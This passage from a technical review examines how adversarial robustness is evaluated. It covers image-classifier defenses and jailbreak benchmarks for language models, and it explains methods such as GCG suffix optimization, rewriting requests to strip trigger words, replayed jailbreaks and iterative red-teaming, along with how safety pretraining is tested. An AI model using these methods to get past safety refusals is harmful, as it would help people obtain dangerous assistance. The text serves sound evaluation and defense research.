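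The other case, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, looked much stronger, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. An ordinary classifier proposes a label, and an adversarially trained detector for that label then accepts or rejects the image. The developers tested this defense with an attack that first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong labels. But the attacker needs to fool the detector for the label the classifier proposes, which may be a different one. If the classifier answers "dog" while the attack raises the "truck" detector's score, the "dog" detector can still reject the image.

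For each wrong label, Tramèr and colleagues altered the image to make the classifier choose that label and the label's detector accept it. They kept the most successful attack across all the wrong labels. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of harmless images.

A third defense, which combined many small classifiers through an error-correcting code, failed one of the 2019 checks in its developers' own results. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing because an attacker can turn any picture plain gray. They took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but an unstable series of logarithms and exponentials was ruining the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed it, searched more thoroughly for successful attacks, and cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to under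 5%.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Results from language models have since weakened that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 13% of a collection of real image defenses without human help, and a stronger model broke 21%. Those models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

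### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of the errors in earlier tests had nothing to do with the particular defense. Developers chose a poor step size, stopped too early or used a loss function that gave no useful gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, dealt with these by combining four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

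- Auto-PGD with the usual loss starts with large steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if progress has slowed, and resumes from the best image so far.
- A second version of Auto-PGD uses a loss based on a ratio of scores and aims at up to nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

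An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The ratio loss removes the fault that had made defensive distillation look strong. If *y* is the correct label and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, its simplest form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio loss by the same amount, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. On one CIFAR-10 defense, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% with the usual loss and reduced it to zero with the ratio loss.

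Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published networks that did not use randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack that let readers compare defenses on the same images, under the same limits and against the same attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), *RobustBench* was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

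The leaderboard's entry rules reflect the limits of a standard attack suite. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimization while classifying. Athalye and colleagues had needed special methods to get around these features, and Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that handles them reliably.

AutoAttack can overstate a defense's robustness even when the defense meets the rules. *k*-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change the network's scores abruptly. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for one network, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had beaten the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, which should not happen. They then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts, which reduced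 accuracy to 7.4%.

For another network with the same defense, Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near the image at each step. That attack cut accuracy from a reported 50% to 0.16%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The warning means that developers may need an attack fitted to the defense, which someone still has to design.

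*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raised the opposite worry, that AutoAttack's adversarial images are so easy to detect that they would almost never work in practice. This holds only if the attacker ignores the detector. There is little reason to rely on that, since Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attacks designed to evade detection could defeat all ten detectors they examined.

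### Robustness from data alone

A developer who uses safety pretraining changes the data before training the model in the usual way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with images. They argued that photographs contain two kinds of useful patterns: robust ones, such as clear edges, and fragile ones that people can't see and that a small change can reverse. If networks are vulnerable because they rely on fragile patterns, then a network trained in the usual way on images without those patterns should be robust.

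To build such a "robust dataset", Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network. Let *g*(*x*) be the list of numbers that an inner layer of this network computes for image *x*. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the inner layer gave nearly the same response:

$$\min_{x_r}\;\big\|g(x)-g(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The altered picture *x*ᵣ has the same label as *x*. Since the robust network should ignore fragile patterns, *x*ᵣ should contain only robust patterns that match its label. A new network trained normally on these pictures showed some resistance to PGD attacks, which many researchers took as evidence that robustness could come from the data.

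In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) directly optimized the training images so that a classifier fitted to them would do well on attacked test images. The classifier was a mathematical stand-in for a very wide neural network. On MNIST, changing only the training data raised its accuracy under PGD attack from 0.07% to 42.94%, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell by less than one percentage point.

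Attacks that did not use gradients broke these classifiers once the limit on changes to the image was large enough. The classifiers' gradients had almost vanished, and Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on the dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. The training data alone had caused this gradient masking, which usually came from something developers had added to the network or its processing.

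In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly varying training images, and that this can greatly affect the result. They therefore built their own robust datasets from CIFAR-10 and retested the idea with a limit of 4/255, half the usual one. In one comparison, accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack.

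Li and colleagues also trained networks on robust pictures with four learning methods, three of which don't use labels. The least robust combination scored 0.23% under AutoAttack. They concluded that such data can't give good robustness without changes to the training method.

Data alone may have a small effect on robustness rather than none. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses from 2020, deletes random pixels from each image and reconstructs it, both before training and before classification. Without adversarial training, it kept 35% accuracy under its developers' attack and 15% under an attack fitted to the defense. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained network without the reconstruction step, they could not push its accuracy below 10%, although it had never seen an adversarial example. They left open whether a stronger attack could.

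### Extra data inside adversarial training

Training data made a much larger difference when developers used it inside adversarial training, which keeps generating attacks against the network as it trains. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added extra images, and Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) added a pretraining stage. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained one network with extra images and another with synthetic ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, with figures from Croce and Hein and from Croce and colleagues.

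| Method | Unaltered images | Under the developers' attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| With pretraining (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| With extra images (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| With synthetic images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 88.50% | 64.58% | 64.64% |
| With extra images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 92.23% | 66.56% | 66.58% |

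These gains persisted under AutoAttack. Extra images gave Carmon and colleagues a 15.5-point advantage over the basic method both in the original tests and under AutoAttack. The advantage from pretraining rose from 10.4 to 10.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues had already used AutoAttack together with another attack, so their figures barely changed.

AutoAttack is more reliable on adversarially trained networks than on unusual defenses, because adversarially trained networks generally don't mask their gradients. Many researchers have attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the top two attacks on the leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points.

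The data's share of each gain is less certain, because the networks and training recipes also differ. For example, the two networks from Rebuffi and colleagues are very large. Rice and colleagues (2020) used no extra images and reached 53.42% under AutoAttack by stopping adversarial training early, only 1.5 points below the result with pretraining. By the developers' own figures, the network from Rice and colleagues scored slightly higher than the pretrained one, at 58% against 57.4%.

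Still, Croce and colleagues considered extra data clearly helpful for accuracy, with or without an attack. But it has not eliminated the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* found that the best robust networks remained much less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images.

The image results suggest that more or better data helped when the developer also searched for the network's current weaknesses, but did little when used instead of that search. Safety pretraining is closer to the second case, in which robust datasets replaced the search.

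### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, repeated much of this history. Its classifier takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions as input and draws predictions from several of its inner layers. A rule called CrossMax rescales the layers' scores and, for each label, uses the third-highest score instead of the average. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, the classifier reached 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels.

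They had tested the classifier with AutoAttack. They also observed that attacks on it produced recognizable features of the target, such as parts of a cat, which researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its published code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. In the table, each row that begins with "plus" adds to the attack in the row above.

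| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus a search on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second fitted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

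The fitted attacks used only existing techniques. The defense also relies on randomness, which the RobustBench rules exclude. Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that would have exposed the problem without a new attack. They replaced the network's last layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one for only 60% of the images.

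The first version of the retest contained an error. Its attack ran in several stages and measured the limit from the result of the previous stage instead of from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that some changes reached 160/255 when the limit was 8/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort maintains that the defense keeps some robustness under properly limited attacks, and accuracies of 11% and 14% are consistent with that. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

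### Where the comparison with language models is weak

Image researchers can settle most disputes of this kind because they can score attacks without a judge and agree on how much an attacker may change an image. Jailbreak tests have no agreed limit on how far an attacker may rewrite a request. Some of the 2019 checks are also less informative for language models. For example, an unlimited attack on an image classifier must always succeed, but no prompt is certain to extract knowledge that a language model never acquired.

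Automatic attacks are also much more effective on images than on text. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust a pixel's brightness very slightly, whereas text consists of separate tokens with no intermediate values. A language model's resistance to an automatic attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than an image classifier's.

Adversarial training, the most dependable image defense, may also be hard to carry over because it scales poorly to large models, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes.

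AutoAttack is a standard test, but it searches for new adversarial examples on every network instead of using a fixed set of inputs. The image equivalent of a fixed jailbreak set would be a collection of adversarial examples made on another network. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best attacks that reuse such examples usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claim that a defense is 50% accurate under attack.

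## How jailbreak test sets were built, 2023 to 2024

Researchers who tested language models from 2023 on mostly started from a shared list of harmful requests. They could send those requests as written or use them as goals for an attack, and they called the result an attack success rate (ASR) in both cases.

### The lists and their authors

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a language model without safety training to generate most of their harmful requests. They wrote 50 themselves, showed the model five at a time, and asked it for ten more each time. The released list, AdvBench, has 520 requests. Another 50 prompts came from the red-teaming track of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

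For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests by hand that would violate those policies. Half of the 400 text requests are short and self-contained. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and the remaining 100 come with a passage of context that makes the answer hard to find with a search engine.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless requests reveal whether a model has a low attack success rate (ASR) only because it refuses everything. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) combines 221 new requests with 92 from older sources. It includes only requests that leading models refused and for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour.

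| Set | Harmful prompts | Harms | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Threats, discrimination, misinformation, cybercrime, dangerous or illegal advice | People, or a search for refusal phrases |
| HarmBench | 400 text, 110 with images | Seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and drugs, copyright and harassment | A Llama 2 model trained as a judge, with a separate text-matching check for copyright |
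| JailbreakBench | 100 | Ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies | Llama 3 70B with written instructions |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Illegal goods, non-violent crime, hate, disinformation, violence, sexual content | GPT-4o mini with a scoring guide, or a small trained model |

The test sets overlap. Mazeika and colleagues modeled their 200 short requests on AdvBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge. JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from the Trojan Detection Challenge and HarmBench. In StrongREJECT, 25 of the prompts come from AdvBench. A developer who reports low attack success rates for a safety-pretrained model on several of these sets has therefore run fewer independent tests than it seems.

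### Plain requests, replayed jailbreaks and fresh attacks

A published attack success rate (ASR) may come from sending the requests without a jailbreak, replaying jailbreaks found earlier on other models, or running a new attack on the model under test. Zou and colleagues did all three. They searched for strings of text that made small open models comply, then added those strings to 388 requests and sent them to commercial models. The table counts a replay as successful if any of four strings worked.

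| Model | Plain requests | Replayed strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

Plain requests did little to distinguish these models. This is true of StrongREJECT by design, because Souly and colleagues removed requests that models at the time would answer. A safety method cannot show much improvement on a list if the untreated model already refuses nearly everything on it.

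Replayed jailbreaks are more informative, but the 2.1% for Claude 2 shows only that strings found on other models rarely worked on it. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks transferred from undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst-case rate. The 86.6% for GPT-3.5 was also a lower bound. One member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed, and nearly all of them then worked.

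The success of a new attack depends on how well the attacker searches. Zou and colleagues ran four search methods directly on Llama 2-7B-Chat, each looking for one string that would jailbreak the model on many requests. On 100 requests that the searches had not used, the success rates were 0%, 1%, 35% and 84%. A developer who tried only the two weakest methods could have reported that the model resisted optimized attacks.

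### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The method that reached 84% was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker adds about 20 tokens to a harmful request and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that has begun to agree will often continue. Let *x* be the request with the added tokens and *y* the agreeing opening. The attacker minimizes

$$L(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

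Because tokens have no intermediate values, the attacker can use the gradient only to estimate which single-token replacements might lower the loss. At each step the attacker computes the actual loss for 512 of these replacements and keeps the one with the lowest.

A usual GCG run has 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations of the model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, also count 500 gradient computations. An attacker who searches separately for each request repeats this computation each time. The attacker also needs the model's weights, so Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, class GCG as an attack with full access.

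Running GCG with its original settings on a defended model is an optimized attack but not an adaptive one. The affirmative opening it targets, its loss and its number of steps were chosen before the defense existed, and the attacker has not examined how the defense works or checked whether a low loss still leads to a harmful answer.

Beyer and colleagues measured how readily various models produce the standard agreeing opening in reply to a harmless request. Several models with extra safety training gave it an extremely low probability even for that request, probably because their developers had used similar openings in training. GCG will do poorly against such a model even if the model would give a harmful answer with a different opening. This resembles the masked gradients of the image defenses, and an attacker who noticed it could choose a different opening.

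For R2D2, a defense from the HarmBench team, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG attacks. The model resisted GCG better than any earlier defense and held up fairly well against other attacks that try to make it begin its reply with the same opening. But according to Beyer and colleagues, it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request and doesn't depend much on a fixed opening.

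GCG can also fail because of implementation details. Llama 2 begins every answer with an invisible space token. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of the target, GCG succeeded on 63% of requests after 250 steps, compared with 91% when they included it. On a newer Llama model, the rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of prompt format and numerical precision, and fell to 47% when they omitted the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. A tester who makes such a mistake only on the treated model will report a false gain in robustness.

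### Trigger words

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that AdvBench and HarmBench measure how models react to alarming words. Many of the requests name a crime or say the user wants to avoid getting caught, wording that a person with bad intentions would rarely use. Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request to remove such wording while keeping the harmful purpose and details, then sent both versions to ten models.

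| Set | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, after one rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (207 requests) | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (200 requests) | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT (288 requests) | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The first rewrite used no feedback from the model under test, so the reworded requests are in effect a second fixed set with the same goals. When Golchin and Wetter used feedback to rewrite the failed requests a few more times, the rate reached at least 90% on every model.

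The rewriting also changed which models looked safest. On HarmBench, Grok 4 complied with 36% of the original requests and GPT-4o with 0.5%. After one rewrite, Grok 4 complied with 80% and GPT-4o with 89%. This compares models from different companies, not one model with and without a safety method, but a method that mainly teaches a model to recognize alarming words could produce the same pattern.

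The exact rates may be too high because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, and it might label too many answers to its own rewrites as harmful. But Golchin and Wetter set a stricter standard for the rewritten requests than for the originals, requiring an answer to be both unsafe and usable in practice. Judge error would have to be very large to explain a rise of 70 or 80 points.

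### Prompts that age or leak into training

Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their strings before publishing and expected the examples to stop working. The next year, Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They suggested that developers may have trained the newer models against such strings. That training would make the models more robust to the old strings, but it would be little evidence that they could resist strings nobody has found yet.

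Entire attack methods also become outdated. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and a GPT-4o judge throughout. GPT-5.1 complied with 29.5% of requests on average, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Three of the attacks that never worked on GPT-5.1 (AIM, TAP and DeepInception) date from 2023. GPT-5.1 would have received a perfect score on a benchmark fixed that year with only those three attacks.

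The most effective kind of attack also depended on the model. Attacks that try many independent variations succeeded 50.9% of the time on GPT-5.1, while those that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers succeeded 26.8% of the time. On the older GPT-4, the rates were 45.0% and 71.5%, respectively. If a safety method changes which attacks work best, comparing the treated and untreated models on a single attack can overstate or understate the gain in robustness.

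Public prompts can also end up in the training data. Mazeika and colleagues reserved 410 of their 510 prompts for testing and asked developers not to tune on them or on requests with the same meaning. But anyone can download the list, and web pages that quote it can enter a pretraining corpus by accident. Chao and colleagues published a collection of working jailbreaks partly so that developers could train against them. If a model has been trained against these jailbreaks, testing it on them measures memorization more than robustness.

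Golchin and Wetter suspect that companies' internal tests and safety training rely on the same trigger words as the public sets. Their indirect evidence is that rewrites designed around AdvBench and HarmBench worked on every model they tried. But models might just as well have learned to refuse prompts with alarming words from ordinary safety data, without seeing a benchmark prompt. Either way, a developer who adds thousands of written refusals to a pretraining corpus should check how many of them resemble the test prompts.

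### Small samples

For *n* independent prompts and a measured rate *p*, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A measured rate of 8% on 100 prompts has a margin of error of 5.3 points, so the true rate could easily be from 3% to 13%. A perfect score on a small set is also weak evidence, because a model that complies with 5% of such requests has about an 8% chance of refusing every prompt in a set of 50, the size of the Trojan Detection Challenge's set.

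Large gains are still detectable despite this problem. If Maini and colleagues had used only 100 prompts per model, the margin of error on their 30-point fall in ASR would have been about 11 points. The problem is more serious when developers compare two safety methods that differ by a few points, or claim that a small remaining ASR is close to zero. The margin of error also covers only random variation among similar prompts, and doesn't account for an attacker who writes different ones.

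Near-duplicates reduce the effective sample size further. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter found that only about 11% of AdvBench requests were clearly distinct from all the others, compared with 94% of school mathematics problems on the same measure. When they merged close duplicates under a more lenient rule, 207 of the 520 requests remained. This smaller sample increases the margin of error for a rate of 8% from 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

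Researchers often shrink the sets further because attacks like GCG take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with no explanation of how the prompts were chosen. Beyer and colleagues concede that 50 prompts are enough to demonstrate a very strong attack.

### What judges get wrong

Early papers often used a list of refusal phrases to judge whether an attack had succeeded. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the listed phrases, which included "Sorry", "illegal" and "OpenAI". Under this rule, a rambling answer with no useful content can count as a jailbreak, while complete harmful instructions count as a refusal if they include a warning that the act is illegal.

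Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 answers, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct verdict. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The table shows five of the six judges.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
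| HarmBench judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

If a judge has the same catch rate *t* and false-alarm rate *f* on both models, the false alarms partly cancel, and the measured gain is smaller than the difference between the true rates α:

$$\text{measured gain}=(t-f)\,(\alpha_U-\alpha_T)$$

At the error rates in the table, the Llama 3 judge would measure a true gain of 32 points as about 27, and the phrase list would measure it as about 9. Gains would shrink less on easy material such as plain refusals, because Chao and colleagues deliberately included answers that are hard to judge.

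Judge errors can exaggerate a robustness gain only if they differ between the treated and untreated models. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5.27 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models. The difference varied even among four models built from the same Mistral base, which are related in much the same way as a treated and an untreated model.

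Errors by an automated judge can change the outcome of a comparison. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a test of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, estimating the results from a published chart. An automated judge put the failure rates at about 12.5% for o1 and 21% for Claude, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Human checkers found rates of 8% and 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

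### When tests exaggerate the danger

Souly and colleagues found that fixed tests can also make models look more vulnerable than they are. They had five people rate each of 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts, from useless to fully harmful, and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase list scored answers 0.48 too high on average. Four other older judges scored them 0.15 to 0.35 too high, and only OpenAI's moderation tool scored them too low. The HarmBench judge and the StrongREJECT scoring guide were within about 0.01 of the human average.

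The StrongREJECT score gives no credit for willingness alone:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but contains nothing useful scores 0, like a refusal.

The older judges made mistakes because jailbreaks often make a model less competent. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that refusals could not affect the result. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. Researchers had reported in one paper that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues repeated one of that paper's showcase examples, GPT-4 gave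 vague answers of no practical use.

The models were still vulnerable. The best single jailbreak scored 0.74 on GPT-4o, and choosing the best of the 37 for each request raised the average score to 0.95. Most of the jailbreaks were weaker than claimed, but an attacker who could try all of them would almost always succeed.

Inflated scores can also make a safety method look more effective than it is. Suppose a small untreated model answers harmful requests with useless rambling, and the treated version declines them. Scoring with a phrase list would show a large fall in ASR, although neither version helped anyone do harm.

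Better judges now exist, though researchers still disagree about their quality. Chao and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge raised many false alarms, while Souly and colleagues found almost no overall bias in it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human verdicts. JADES, a newer method, did best, and the StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges also agreed well with people. Even a good judge needs enough text to assess. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length could change the ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods, and they fixed the limit at 512 tokens.

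### Test sets that can be renewed

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the convenience of a fixed set while replacing its prompts regularly. They ran several attacks on four small open models, using HarmBench requests as goals, and pooled the resulting prompts. They then kept the prompts that worked on the most models and sent them unchanged to ten other models.

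The selected prompts had an average success rate of 81.8%, compared with 18.4% for the plain HarmBench requests and 53.1% for prompts drawn at random from the pool. The strongest prompts separated only 71% of model pairs with confidence, because they succeeded against nearly every model. A selection that drew more evenly from all the requests had a lower success rate, 73.3%, but separated 84% of pairs.

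Fang and colleagues update the attacks instead of the prompts. Their system uses language models to turn a research paper into a working attack in 28 minutes on average. It reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates on average within 0.3 points of the published ones. So far it covers only text attacks that don't need the model's weights, which excludes GCG, and it doesn't test added defenses.

Both approaches deal with ageing and make contamination less likely, but neither produces an adaptive attack. The distilled prompts are those that work on ordinary models, which an untreated model is likely to resemble more than a treated one does. A renewed set could therefore still overstate the gain from a safety method, even if ASR is much higher for both models.

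## Safety built into pretraining, 2023 to 2025

Most of the models in those tests had learned to refuse harmful requests in post-training. Some researchers have tried to intervene earlier, by changing what a model learns from its pretraining text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of doing this on very small models, then attacked those models with prompts that improved over ten rounds. Maini and colleagues (2025) combined a similar technique with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons in a larger model, but tested that model only on fixed sets of requests.

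### Conditional training

Korbak and colleagues were wary of filtering because it wastes useful data and might make a model less robust. They wanted the model to learn from bad text without copying it.

Their most successful method was conditional training. A scoring program rates each sentence in the corpus. The developer puts a "good" marker before every sentence that reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker before every other one, then pretrains the model in the usual way on the labeled text. For a document with sentences *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and markers *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, training maximizes

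$$\log p_\theta(c_1,x_1,c_2,x_2,\dots,c_m,x_m)$$

The model learns which kind of sentence tends to follow each marker. During use, the operator puts the good marker at the start, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

The other four methods were filtering, a penalty for predicting bad text, and two ways of giving better-rated text more weight. Korbak and colleagues tried all five on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They aimed to reduce toxic language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python code.

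When the models wrote without a prompt, conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. The same classifier scored both the training text and the models' output, so part of the improvement may come from models learning to avoid whatever that classifier detects.

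### Ten rounds of red-teaming

Korbak and colleagues then used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to attack each of their models. They started with a pool of prompts written by people and repeated three steps for ten rounds:

1. Send each new prompt *a* to the model under test several times and compute *u*(*a*), the average badness of its answers.
2. Draw four prompts from the pool at random, favoring those that drew bad answers. The chance of drawing a prompt is proportional to *e*^(*u*(*a*)/β), where a smaller β makes the preference stronger.
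3. Show the four prompts to InstructGPT, ask for text likely to cause the same kind of failure, and add 20 new prompts to the pool.

The search was run separately on each model and guided by that model's answers. But InstructGPT had no information about how the defenses worked, and the procedure was the same for every defense. The test is therefore stronger than a fixed set of prompts but weaker than a full adaptive attack.

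After ten rounds of the attack, the models with conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary models on toxicity and personal information, which is close to their advantage without any attack. Conditional training also held up better when it covered all of pretraining. On personal information, the attack took ten rounds to do as much damage to a model trained this way as it did in one round to a model that had received labeled text only late in training.

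Scores for every method kept getting worse over successive rounds of the attack, with no clear sign of leveling off. Korbak and colleagues concluded that an attacker who could only write prompts would still find weaknesses. The penalty for predicting bad text produced the most robust model on toxicity but the least robust on personal information.

The attack was weak by current standards. It added only 200 prompts per trial, and the main result is an average over the whole pool, whereas a real attacker would use the best prompt. The models were also too small to serve as assistants and had not been trained to refuse requests. The experiment shows that labeled pretraining text can make a model less likely to produce toxic language under attack, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would refuse to help with a crime.

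### The Safety Pretraining recipe

Maini and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 14 times the size of Korbak's. They followed the training setup of SmolLM2, an open model, and used mostly educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks.

They first gave each text a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5 (text such as violent threats or instructions for crimes). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample. Two cheaper models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small classifier, then scored the corpus, and each text received the higher score.

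On text held back for testing, the pair flagged 95% of what GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, while a widely used profanity filter caught 3%. But the pair gave a score of 3 or higher to only 75% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored that high, so some of the more harmful text probably received milder treatment than intended.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote texts scored 1 to 3 in educational formats such as podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between a parent and child. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Maini and colleagues required every sentence to be safe when read alone. Early rewrites left out too much, so they told the model to keep all the ideas and change how it presented them. The rewritten texts totaled about 100 billion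 tokens.

Texts scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. Maini and colleagues often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations to vary the dialogues. The Llama model then turned the dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson, in the style of an educational website.

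Maini and colleagues also adapted the idea of markers from earlier work, including that of Korbak and colleagues. They inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions only in text that the scoring had flagged as unsafe. The number of tags was 5% of the text's length in tokens, which gave a lower ASR than 3% or 10%.

### One step of SafeBeam

Because the model has learned that the tag appears only in unsafe text, it should give the tag a higher probability when its own answer is becoming unsafe. Maini and colleagues used this to steer the finished model with a decoding method called SafeBeam, which chooses the tokens of an answer.

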